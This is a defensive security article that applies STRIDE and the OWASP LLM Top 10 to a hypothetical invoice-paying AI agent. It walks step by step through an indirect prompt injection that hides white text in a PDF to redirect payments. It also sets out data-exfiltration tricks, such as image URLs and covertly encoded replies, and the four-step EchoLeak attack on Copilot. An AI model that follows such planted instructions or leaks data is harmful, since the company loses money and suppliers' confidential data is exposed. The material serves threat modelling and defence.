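*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh letter, A, for attacks specific to AI agents: prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool use and interference with the model's reasoning. The extra letter makes these attacks hard to forget. But A stands for a type of system, whereas each of the original six letters corresponds to a security property. The countermeasures that the paper's software proposes for A include cleaning the input and checking the integrity of the context, which address tampering, and controlling access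 to tools, which addresses elevation of privilege. An analyst who has filed a threat under A therefore still has to work out which property it violates.

ASTRIDE is also a program in which several models that can read images list the threats in a system diagram, and another model combines their lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 synthetic examples. Training made a clear difference in the cases they show. One model found one threat in a diagram before training and three afterwards. They also noticed signs of overfitting, meaning that the model did worse on new diagrams than on its training diagrams. They give no figures for how many threats the program misses or invents, so an assessor could use it for suggestions but has no basis for relying on it.

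### How much analysts find

The best-known measurements of STRIDE are from 2015 and concern ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 final-year master's students working in teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They called the study descriptive because it did not compare STRIDE with any other method. In the first two years of the study, 81% of the threats the teams reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. In the third year, when the system had login and access controls, the figures were 76% and 31%.

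Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another 8 of 60, and spending more hours didn't reliably help. The teams overlooked denial-of-service threats most often. They made the most mistakes on repudiation, where about as many entries were wrong as right, often because the students described the threat too vaguely. They didn't find the method hard and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

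Scandariato and colleagues counted missed threats against Microsoft's published threat catalogue, so the 36% measures how thoroughly beginners worked through a known list. A threat missing from the catalogue, as prompt injection would have been, couldn't count as overlooked. For an agent, gaps in the catalogue matter at least as much as overlooked entries, and two studies from 2026 are relevant to these gaps.

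In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave two tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications whose makers had deliberately included security flaws, 70 in all. They then counted how many of the flaws matched the threats each tool identified. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from fixed STRIDE rules, covered 39. In one application, a bank with an AI customer-support assistant, it missed all 10 flaws connected with the assistant. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses a language model and covered 65, including all 10.

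However, ThreMoLIA also uses STRIDE, and adds the OWASP LLM list and other collections of attacks on AI. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the threat information each tool uses than about STRIDE's six categories. The count also didn't penalise irrelevant threats, and the best result for the bank combined two sets of runs. The tool's model may have been trained on material about the two applications, although Adamov and colleagues changed the applications' names.

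The system in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the invoice agent. A small company uses it to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports, with language models doing part of the work. It has 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows, so STRIDE-per-element would produce 166 questions before any extra ones for logs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three published methods to the parts that involve language models and compared the results with the 2025 edition of the OWASP LLM list.

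The STRIDE-based method found threats to data, models and availability but missed prompt injection, even though the system reads emails from strangers. The other two methods found prompt injection in all four processes examined. None of the three found excessive agency, supply-chain flaws or unsafe handling of the model's output. These results come from a single case, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which OWASP entries. Seven members of the company's development team later read the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that the team wouldn't have thought of it without help.

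Other analysts avoid the gap by supplying the missing knowledge themselves. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, starts with a full STRIDE-per-element analysis and combines it with the OWASP LLM list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The threats it identifies include stolen passwords and intercepted traffic as well as manipulated prompts.

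### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE assumes every part of a system has a fixed role, whereas an agent can be a process, a store, a flow and an actor at once. Leath and Huang add that the danger lies in a whole chain of events. They give the example of a scanner that correctly flags a program for running commands but misses that a model chooses the commands after reading untrusted text. STRIDE-per-element has the same weakness because the analyst looks at one part at a time. In the invoice agent, reading an email, changing a record and scheduling a payment are each permitted, and the fraud consists of doing them in that order.

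In the first example in Bishop Fox's article, an agent that only looks up travel data in an internal database faces much the same threats as an ordinary program would, and STRIDE covers them. For a more independent agent that books flights, Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO, a method that analyses an AI system layer by layer. One of the flaws it finds is that the agent can edit the database of approvals, which Bishop Fox notes is also tampering in STRIDE's terms. Bishop Fox also reports that some organisations start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

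That assumption is close to Brauchler's exercise of putting an attacker in the model's place, and it answers much of the criticism. The analyst no longer has to decide whether the model is a process or an actor. For the invoice agent, the analyst can find both the split payments and the changed account numbers by asking what the gateway would let through, without any special theory of language models. The chain of steps is still a problem, but the analyst can trace it back from the gateway. *MATRA* (2026) goes further and starts with the damage a company wants to avoid, then uses attack trees, which are diagrams of the different routes to a goal, to judge how likely that damage is.

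Shostack, who ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, takes a middle position. He thinks STRIDE still applies to the entire system and that data flow diagrams need no new symbols for language models. But he accepts that STRIDE may not always cover threats specific to these models, so he proposes a second list for them, PHANTOM-B. Its eight headings include prompt injection, hallucination (factually wrong output) and over-reliance (accepting a model's results without checking them). In his example of prompt injection, a model that decides expense claims on its own approves one because it contains a story about a grandmother who always approved such claims to keep her staff loyal.

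The claim that STRIDE fails is therefore too strong for a system like the invoice agent, as long as the analyst knows to distrust the model. That knowledge isn't part of STRIDE, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' case shows what can happen without it. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling analysts to treat the model as hostile helps, by giving two groups the same agent and only one group the instruction. STRIDE is also little help when the agent makes a mistake within its permissions, such as paying the same invoice twice.

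### What the diagram added

A reviewer using the OWASP LLM list would probably have found some of the same problems. The agent's power to change bank details is excessive agency, and the flood of emails is unbounded consumption. The altered contract might come up under data poisoning, but only if the reviewer knew about the nightly job that fills the index. The diagram's missing arrow into the index revealed that job.

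The gap in the log is harder to find with the OWASP list, because none of its ten entries covers record-keeping. STRIDE covers it under repudiation, a category the analyst has to consider seven times when working through the diagram.

The forged approval is an ordinary fault in the connection between two programs. It doesn't resemble a known weakness of language models, so a reviewer looking for problems with the model would have little reason to examine that connection. The analyst found the fault because flow 11, which runs from the dashboard to the gateway, crosses a trust boundary.

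## Checking for prompt injection and excessive agency

A reviewer using the OWASP LLM list starts from known weaknesses instead of a diagram. Prompt injection (LLM01) lets an outsider give the agent a wrong instruction, and excessive agency (LLM03) largely determines how much harm that instruction can do.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied only on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners about which risks mattered most. For the 2026 edition, OWASP gave recorded incidents a quarter of the weight. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the 7,714 incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and that the team built classifiers to read and sort the records.

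The project leaders kept most of the weight on the vote so that one noisy year of data could not override the practitioners' collective judgement. The incident data's quarter of the weight is still enough to move an entry by about a tier when the data and the vote differ widely, as they did for misinformation. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. With equal weights it would presumably be higher still, and prompt injection, which is first because of the vote, might not lead.

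The incident data are counts, not rates, so if companies ran ten times as many agents this year as last, incidents involving agents would probably rise even if each agent had become safer. Public databases also cover some failures much better than others. They usually list a flaw in a widely used program, but a company that pays €4,000 to a fraudster has little reason to tell anyone.

Even with perfect data, the list would rank risks across all applications, from shopping chatbots to coding assistants, and the order for the invoice agent is different. Unbounded consumption is sixth on the list, but a spending cap limits that loss to a known sum. Vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, yet a search that returns the wrong supplier's contract could make the agent approve wrong prices month after month. *LLM in the Middle* sorts threats by deployment type as well as severity, which is closer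 to what a single company needs.

The 2026 document also contains a diagram that is more useful for a single system than the ranking. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the list, describes the diagram as three rings, with ways into the system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and the resulting harm at the centre. Attacks move inwards through the rings, while defenders start at the centre by deciding which harm the system must never cause, then work outwards to decide what each ring has to stop. Eric concludes that there is no standard order for fixing the ten entries. For the invoice agent, the harm at the centre is money sent to the wrong account, so the reviewer should start with the payment tool.

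### From an email to a payment

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the instruction. For example, a clerk might try to get the agent to ignore its approval limit. In indirect injection, the instruction is in something the model reads while working, such as an email, a contract or a web page. Indirect injection matters more for the invoice agent because anyone can send an invoice, whereas the company knows who its clerks are.

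The fraudulent cleaning invoice with a line of white type on a white background is an indirect attack. In the first design it would work like this:

1. The email arrives at the public invoice address with a PDF attached. A clerk who opened the PDF would see an ordinary bill for €4,000.
2. The controller extracts the text. The extraction software ignores colour, so the white line comes out like any other line.
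3. The controller puts the text into the context window with the company's instructions and passages from the contract. Since the window has no reliable internal boundary, the model may take the white line for an instruction.
4. The model replies with a tool call that replaces the cleaning firm's account number.
5. The gateway finds that the call has the right form and passes it on. The service account has the right to change bank details, so the finance system accepts the change.
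6. The controller adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The model compares the invoice with the contract, finds the price correct and schedules the payment. At €4,000, it needs no approval.

The false account number stays in the supplier record, so the payment for next month's genuine invoice also goes to the fraudster, even though nothing is wrong with the email containing that invoice. This can continue until the cleaning firm asks why it hasn't been paid.

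Attackers can now also hide instructions in images and audio, Pete Pickerill of the software company Liquibase told ReversingLabs. Many suppliers send scanned invoices, and a filter that reads only the body of the email would miss instructions hidden in them.

The instruction can also reach the agent indirectly, rather than straight from an outsider's email. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, quotes the new edition on "trusted-surface" injection. The attacker plants text in a channel that the organisation trusts but that carries few rights, such as a support ticket or feedback form, and the model acts on it with its own, greater rights. The invoice agent's memory could become such a channel.

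### Filters and training

A filter between steps 2 and 3 holds back text that resembles an injected instruction. Training affects step 4. The developer shows the model many attacks and rewards it for ignoring them. Both are worth having, but neither is guaranteed to stop an attack. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero".

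A low success rate per email protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can easily send more emails. Suppose the model follows the instructions in one hostile email in 100. An attacker who sends 100 different ones then has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming that the attempts are independent. Attackers can also adapt to a particular defence, and *Why Every Defense Against Prompt Injection Gets Broken* (Elumalai, 2026) cites tests in which all twelve defences failed. Wilson thinks that the leading models are getting better at resisting manipulation but that attackers are improving faster.

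Filters can also hold honest mail. Suppliers do write "please disregard our last invoice and pay this one", which looks much like an injected command. If a filter wrongly held 2% of the 1,195 honest invoices, clerks would have to release about 24 emails a month in order to catch some of the five hostile ones. An accounts department can manage that, but perhaps not three times as many.

### Separating the plan from the data

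*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that divides the work between two models and doesn't depend on either recognising an attack. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second extracts values, such as an amount or a date, from the untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

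The invoice agent's plan would be to extract the amount and account number, find the contract, compare the prices and schedule a payment. The white line would reach only the second model, which can't call a tool or add a step. At worst, that model would return a false amount or account number. Because the software records that the account number came from an email, a rule can stop the payment.

With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office work, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

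The method is least convenient when the right steps depend on the untrusted text. If a clerk asks the agent to read a supplier's email and do whatever the supplier asks, the first model has almost nothing to plan with. The method suits ordinary invoices much better, because the steps for handling them hardly vary. The company could even write that plan by hand and do without the first model.

However, an agent with a fixed plan can still act on false data. If the cleaning firm bills 110 hours for 100 hours of work, the software will correctly record that the figure came from the firm's email, but the agent may still pay the full bill.

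### Checking the action

The tool gateway can stop the attack at step 5, after the model has been deceived. An O'Reilly article recommends that the gateway ignore why the agent proposed an action and check only whether the action is, "on its face, permitted." Ordinary code can make that check the same way every time, which it could never do when judging whether an email is honest.

Red Hat, a software company, also says tools should accept only inputs of a defined type, such as an amount and an invoice number, and reject free-form commands. Tools should also verify authorisation themselves instead of relying on the model. Red Hat warns that guardrails become a brittle layer of rules if the model has broad credentials that never expire. The first design has this problem because the gateway checks the form of each call and then uses an account that can do nearly everything.

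A gateway guarantees only what its rules cover, and only if its code is correct. The rules also determine how much work the agent can no longer do. If a rule forbids the agent to change bank details, for example, a clerk has to make every change.

For the invoice agent, gateway rules should come first because they are simple to write and protect the money directly. A fixed plan is a good second step for invoices from the mailbox, and filters can reduce the number of attacks that reach these controls. This order follows OWASP's advice, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises as designing the system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. A company that assumes this has to decide what the model may do after an attack succeeds, which the entry on excessive agency covers.

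### Why excessive agency rose to third place

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output. The cause may be an injected instruction, a badly worded request or a weak model. Reducing the agent's powers therefore limits the damage from mistakes as well as from attacks.

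The entry rose to third place because companies now use models differently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become normal. Practitioners also reported that the damage was occurring with agents, and incident data supported this. NTTデータ先端技術 points out that the entry gained little new text, and infers that long-expected problems had begun to appear in practice.

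Some of the people who welcome the new ranking have a commercial interest in it. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, and advises reading Wilson's argument with both roles in mind. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes similar praise from several companies that sponsor or support the project. Still, the main remedies are to remove tools and narrow permissions, much of which a company can do without buying anything.

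OWASP divides excessive agency into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality is what the agent's tools can do, permissions are what other systems allow those tools to do, and autonomy is how much the agent does before a person reviews it. The first design has too much of all three, and each needs a different change.

### Removing functions

OWASP advises giving an agent only the tools it needs and each tool only the functions it needs. Its main example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The developer chose a mail plugin that can also send messages, so a malicious email could make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. With a plugin that only reads mail, the assistant could not send anything.

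The invoice agent can search contracts, keep notes, read and change supplier records, schedule payments and send emails. The reviewer asks which step of the job requires each of these abilities. No step requires the agent to change a supplier's bank account number. Suppliers rarely change banks, and when one does, a clerk can enter the new number after phoning the supplier. If ten suppliers changed banks each month and each call took 15 minutes, the calls would take clerks two and a half hours a month.

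The redesign therefore replaces the general tool for changing supplier records with one that can record only the number and status of an invoice. Removing just the bank field would be a mistake, because the agent could still change telephone numbers. A fraudster could have the supplier's telephone number replaced first and the account number a week later. The clerk would then call the fraudster, not the supplier, to check whether the new account number was genuine.

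The email tool also needs tighter limits, because the agent only has to answer suppliers. In the redesign, it can reply only to the address in the supplier's record. The reviewer should also check for abandoned tools that the agent can still use. OWASP describes a plugin that developers tried during testing and later dropped, but that remained available to the agent.

### Issuing permissions for one task

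A tool with a narrow purpose can still use an account with broad permissions. OWASP gives the example of a tool that only needs to read data but connects to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete data. Similarly, the invoice agent's service account can read every supplier's record, although checking an invoice requires only one.

Using separate accounts for clerks' requests and for the mailbox, as proposed with the diagram, solves part of this problem. But if the mailbox account can read every supplier's record, a hostile email from one supplier can still get the agent to read the others' records. The redesign therefore gives the agent a new permission for each invoice. The permission lets the agent read one supplier's record, search that supplier's contracts and propose one payment, and expires after 15 minutes.

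Software outside the model has to decide which supplier the permission covers, because if the model chose, an attacker could name a different supplier in an email. The gateway should compare the sender's address with the supplier records and issue the permission itself. It needs to receive the address directly from the mail server, which adds a thirteenth flow to the diagram. Emails from unknown addresses go to a clerk.

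A fraudster can forge a sender address. If the fraudster poses as the cleaning firm, they get a permission for the firm's record and one payment to its existing account. They can cause trouble with this but can't collect any money.

Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth argues for this approach more generally in ReversingLabs, on the grounds that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. Hayes would put less effort into hardening the model's inputs and more into limiting what it can reach, using short-lived credentials that the company can revoke. Such permissions are more work to run, though. A supplier that sends invoices from three addresses or bills on behalf of a subsidiary won't fit the pattern, and clerks will have to handle those cases until somebody corrects the records.

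### Setting approval rules

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. Constantin reports that Wilson recommends approval for anything hard to reverse. A bank transfer is both high-impact and hard to reverse, so a clerk would have to approve all 1,200 payments. At three minutes each, that would take 60 hours a month, compared with 10 hours for the 200 payments that clerks check now. Clerks approving that many payments, nearly all of them correct, would also be likely to stop reading them carefully.

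The amount alone is a poor guide to which payments need a person. In the redesign, a payment goes through without approval only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The invoice is for no more than €5,000.
- The account number has been in the supplier's record for at least 30 days.
- The finance system shows no earlier payment for the same invoice number.
- The supplier's total over the past 30 days stays under a ceiling that a clerk has set from the contract.

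If 100 of the 1,000 smaller invoices failed one of these tests, clerks would check 300 payments a month, which would take 15 hours. That is five hours more than in the first design, and clerks would spend the extra time on unusual payments.

The gateway can run all four tests in ordinary code, but some of the inputs are less reliable than others. The model reads the invoice number and the total from the PDF, so a prompt injection or a reading error could make either one wrong. The age of the account number and the total paid over 30 days come from the finance system, where the model can't alter them. The ceiling therefore limits the loss even when the model has misread the invoice.

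For the same reason, clerks shouldn't have to rely on the model's summary when they approve a payment. The dashboard should show them the original invoice next to the account number from the finance system.

OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but says they reduce damage without preventing excessive agency. For example, a limit of 100 payments a day would give the clerks time to notice a problem, but would not prevent an individual false payment.

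### How the two weaknesses combine

The expected monthly damage is the number of hostile emails per month multiplied by the share that deceive the model and the average damage each success causes. Filters and training reduce the share that deceive the model, while the redesign reduces the damage from each success.

For the first design, suppose the model follows one in ten of the five hostile emails and each success redirects two payments of €4,000 before anyone notices. The expected loss is 5 × 0.1 × €8,000, or €4,000 a month. A filter that lowered that rate to one in 100 would cut the loss to €400. But if an attacker found a reliable way past the filter, the loss could reach €40,000.

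The redesign changes what a fully deceived model can do.

| What the hostile email makes the model attempt | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the supplier's account number | Succeeds, and redirects later payments too | Fails, because no tool can do it |
| Pay into an account printed on the invoice | Succeeds up to €5,000 | Fails, because the account is not on record |
| Pay a €9,600 invoice in two parts | Succeeds | The permission covers only one payment |
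| Read another supplier's record | Succeeds | The permission covers only one supplier |
| Pay the genuine supplier €4,600 instead of €4,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds if the total is under the ceiling |

The last row shows the remaining loss, which would be €3,000 a month if each of the five hostile emails led to a €600 overpayment. The money would be with known suppliers, so the company could ask for it back or deduct it from the next invoice. The sums are illustrative, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. The attacker's skill affects the filter's result but has little effect on the redesign's.

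OWASP's ring diagram places excessive agency mainly in the middle ring, among the weaknesses that amplify an attack. Eric notes that it has a dotted outline because it can also give an attacker a way in, for example through a tool the attacker already controls. A reviewer who has narrowed all the permissions should therefore still check who wrote the tools.

### How much autonomy is too much

Neither entry answers this. OWASP measures functions and permissions against the minimum necessary for the job, but the company defines the job. If it decides that the agent's work includes keeping bank details up to date, the tool for changing them is necessary and therefore not excessive by that definition. The meaning of "high-impact" also depends on the company, since a €5,000 payment may be serious for a small firm but negligible for a large one.

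Lowering the approval limit from €5,000 to €1,000 would send clerks up to 400 more payments a month, or 20 hours of work at three minutes each. If an hour costs €40, the lower limit has to prevent €800 of losses a month to pay for itself. The OWASP list doesn't include figures for the cost of this extra work or the losses it would prevent.

Some people in the field think this whole approach is misguided. Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", directed at the right things. On this view, an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and adding more gates makes the system less capable without making it secure. Maccherone wants companies to detect failures quickly, find the exact cause and let the system adapt.

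That may work for software that an agent can repair and test again. It suits payments badly, because the company may not get the money back, and an agent that can fix its own security gaps could also open new ones. But the objection to piling up approvals is fair, and it is a reason to prefer removing a tool over asking clerks to approve every use.

Government guidance is more cautious than the OWASP list about where to begin. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises advice that cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued in May 2026. The agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and expecting unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature. Paying invoices is not such a task, but the company could follow the spirit of the advice by letting the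 agent only propose payments for the first three months, with clerks approving all 1,200 a month. The company could then set the first limit based on how many proposals the clerks had corrected and how large the errors were.

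## Checking for disclosure of sensitive information and unsafe output

After the redesign, a hostile email can no longer divert the company's money to a stranger's account. But the agent still reads contracts and bank details and writes to people outside the company. Two more entries on the OWASP LLM list concern its output. For sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), a reviewer looks for confidential data reaching someone who has no right to it. For improper output handling (LLM05), the reviewer looks for other programs that act on the model's text without checking it.

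### Six routes for a leak

According to Infosecurity Magazine, a typical leak starts when users accidentally enter sensitive data. The invoice agent can leak confidential data without such an accident, because the company gives it that data on purpose. The data can also leak through channels other than the agent's answers. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that tests agents, lists tool-call arguments, retrieved passages, logs and even response times among the channels that the 2026 entry covers.

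| Route | Possible leak | Control | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A clerk who deals only with cleaning firms asks about the lawyers' contract, and the index returns it | Search only what the clerk may read | Before retrieval |
| Other suppliers' cases | The controller handles 20 invoices in one context window and mixes up their prices | A new context window for each invoice | Before retrieval |
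| Memory | A note about one firm's discount turns up in a reply to its competitor | Notes labelled by supplier; the controller loads only matching ones | Before retrieval |
| Logs | A technician reads contract terms in the saved context windows | Separate access rights for the log; masked account numbers | At the exit |
| Model provider | The provider stores or loses text that the controller sent | Leave out data the model doesn't need | At the exit, before each call to the model |
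| Outgoing email | The agent quotes another firm's rate | Fixed templates, sent only to the address on record | At the gateway |

Controls before retrieval are the most effective, because text that never enters the context window can't appear later in a reply, a log or the provider's records. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, observes that many retrieval systems start by selecting documents only for relevance. It recommends that software also check whether the user or agent may use each document for the intended purpose, and record each decision with a reason.

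Many real leaks involve no attack. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, describes a search system that works as its developers intended but covers a drive shared with too many people. The invoice agent's nightly job could cause the same problem. If somebody files a confidential settlement in the contract archive by mistake, clerks can search for it the next morning.

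The software also has to check permissions before it searches. HackerDNA warns that similarity search often runs across the whole index and applies permissions only to the results. Even if the software then withholds every document, the number of hits or the response time can reveal that a contract with a certain firm exists.

A language model is a poor substitute for this check. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to enforce role-based access and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic roles and test documents. At that accuracy, with one decision per invoice, the company would get about 180 wrong decisions a month. Some would be needless refusals, and the rest would allow access that should be denied. An ordinary permission table makes neither mistake as long as its entries are correct.

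Checking the clerk's permissions isn't always enough either. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) argues that everyone involved in an exchange, including the recipient of the reply, needs permission for the content. Suppose a clerk who may read all the cleaning contracts asks the agent to draft a reply to one cleaning firm. The clerk's permissions allow the agent to include a competitor's prices in the draft. A hidden instruction in the firm's email could then make the model encode those prices in its choice of words. The paper reports that such an attack can succeed even when a person reads both the email and the reply.

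For drafts to suppliers, the controller should therefore search only documents that both the clerk and the supplier may see. This makes the agent less helpful, since the clerk has to ask for a price comparison separately. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that controls on access and privacy commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

Caches can undo the separation between suppliers. Some systems save an answer and reuse it when a similar question arrives, so a second cleaning firm asking about weekend rates could receive the answer given to the first. The company should keep a separate cache for each supplier or not use a cache.

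The gateway can't protect data from the model provider, because the provider has the text before the model proposes any tool call. A fault on the provider's side could expose that text. *LLM in the Middle* mentions a ChatGPT fault, caused by open-source software, that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. The invoice agent's model needs prices and hours to check a bill, but it doesn't need the bank details on record, since the gateway can compare account numbers itself. The account number printed on a scanned invoice will usually still reach the provider, though.

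Training the model on the company's contracts would open a seventh route for disclosure, which no check at retrieval could block. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person should have access to such a model only if they may read every document used to train it. Suppliers use the invoice agent whenever they write to it, and there is no contract that all of them may read, so under this rule the company can't train the model on any of its contracts.

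For outgoing email, the model can choose a template and supply an invoice number, while the gateway fills in the status and payment date from the finance system. This leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If suppliers sent 150 questions a month and the templates covered 120, clerks would spend five hours writing the other 30 replies, at ten minutes each.

### Why an instruction is not access control

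A developer could instead instruct the model never to reveal one supplier's prices to another. Access control software checks a person's identity against a list of rights and withholds any data that person isn't allowed to see. If the developer relies on the instruction, the prices are already in the context window, and the model has to recognise every question that would give them away.

Some of those questions look harmless. A cleaning firm might ask whether its rate of €38 an hour is higher than its competitor's. If the competitor's rate is a whole number of euros from €31 to €46, there are 16 possibilities. Each truthful yes or no can halve them, so four well-chosen questions are enough to find the rate, even though the agent never states a price.

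An output filter has a similar weakness. Bhatt and colleagues point out that data loss prevention tools match patterns, such as card numbers, and can't tell whether an answer draws on documents the reader isn't allowed to see. For example, such a tool can't tell which contract an hourly rate of €40 came from.

Hidden context exposure (LLM08) is the disclosure of the application's own instructions. The 2025 edition called this entry "system prompt leakage", and it now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and workflow rules. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to assume that hidden context is "discoverable". SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates the consequences from informational, if the text contains no secrets or security rules, to critical, if it contains passwords or the application relies on its secrecy to enforce permissions.

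In the first design, the instructions might include a rule that payments of up to €5,000 need no approval. A fraudster who extracted that rule could bill €4,900 to avoid review. The company should move the limit out of the instructions and into the gateway, but shouldn't count on keeping it secret. A patient supplier could estimate it by noticing which invoices take longer to pay. The other payment rules, such as the 30-day ceiling, have to work even against someone who knows the limit.

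SecureFlag also recommends keeping role names and authorisation requirements out of tool descriptions. Tool names and parameters give an attacker targets even when they reveal no password. A password in the instructions belongs under both LLM02 and LLM08, but the reviewer needs to record it only once. The remedy is to move the password to software that the model can't read.

### When another program interprets the output

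The agent's output becomes dangerous when a program treats part of it as code, a command or an address to visit. Text that a clerk only reads on a screen can mislead the clerk, but it can't do anything by itself. Respan distinguishes unsafe use of output from misinformation, since unsafe use can do harm even if every word is true.

The web dashboard is one such program. Suppose a fraudster puts a script where the supplier's name belongs on an invoice, and the model copies it into its summary. If the dashboard inserts the summary directly into a web page, the clerk's browser runs the script with the clerk's login. The redesigned dashboard attaches proof of that login to every approval, so the script could release an inflated payment of €80,000 without the clerk clicking anything.

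Encoding prevents this because the dashboard replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. The clerk then sees an odd-looking supplier name, which is a useful warning. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises matching the encoding to where the text will appear, because HTML, Markdown (a simple notation for formatting text) and JavaScript each treat different characters as special.

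A database interprets text too. A developer might add a tool that lets the model write database queries to answer clerks' questions about spending. OWASP's *LLM02*, the 2023 version of the entry on output handling, describes a user who asks for a query that deletes every table. If nothing checks the query, the database runs it.

The matching control is a parameterised query, which a developer writes in advance with blanks for values such as the supplier and the month. This works only if the model just fills in the blanks. If the model writes the whole query, the command itself is untrusted, and parameters can't make it safe. The tool should also use a read-only account and check that the clerk is allowed to see that supplier's data.

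Links and images can carry data out of the company. To display an image, a browser requests it from a web address, which can contain other text. If a hostile email makes the model write an image address that ends in a contract price, the attacker's server receives the price as soon as the clerk opens the summary. The dashboard should block all content from outside the company and show links as plain text. Clerks lose nothing important, because the company already has copies of the invoices they need to see.

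A strict schema controls tool arguments by defining exactly which values a tool accepts. An amount has to be a positive number with at most two decimal places. An invoice's status should come from a fixed list such as "received", "disputed" or "paid", because a free-text field could carry a script into the finance system, where another program might later run it. However, a schema doesn't check whether the amount is correct, so it would accept either €4,600 or €4,000.

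The 2026 entry adds terminals, the text windows in which technicians type commands. Certain control codes change what a terminal displays, so a technician reading the invoice agent's log in one could miss an important line. The program that displays the log should remove these codes first.

### EchoLeak

A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files, combined disclosure with unsafe output. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the sequence:

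1. An attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't recognise it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. A second filter removed ordinary outside links but missed the notation that the attacker used.
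4. The employee's software tried to load the address as an image. A browser policy allowed only approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. It passed the data to the attacker's server.

The employee had to use Copilot but didn't have to click on anything. Each defence blocked one form of the attack but not another. The failure of the last defence matters for any company that keeps a list of approved sites, because approving a site that fetches other addresses in effect approves the whole internet.

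GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the EchoLeak vulnerability, lists two severity scores on a scale of 0 to 10. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both rated the danger to confidentiality as high and agreed that an attacker needed no account. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small danger of altered data. The record supports filing EchoLeak under either OWASP entry, because its title describes the flaw as information disclosure and its technical category concerns output that a downstream component misreads.

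Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none. Customers could hardly have noticed an attack, because they would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft was better placed to check for attacks because its service relayed the request.

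The known data theft through EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI product in use, which is too strong if it suggests real victims. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all need private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

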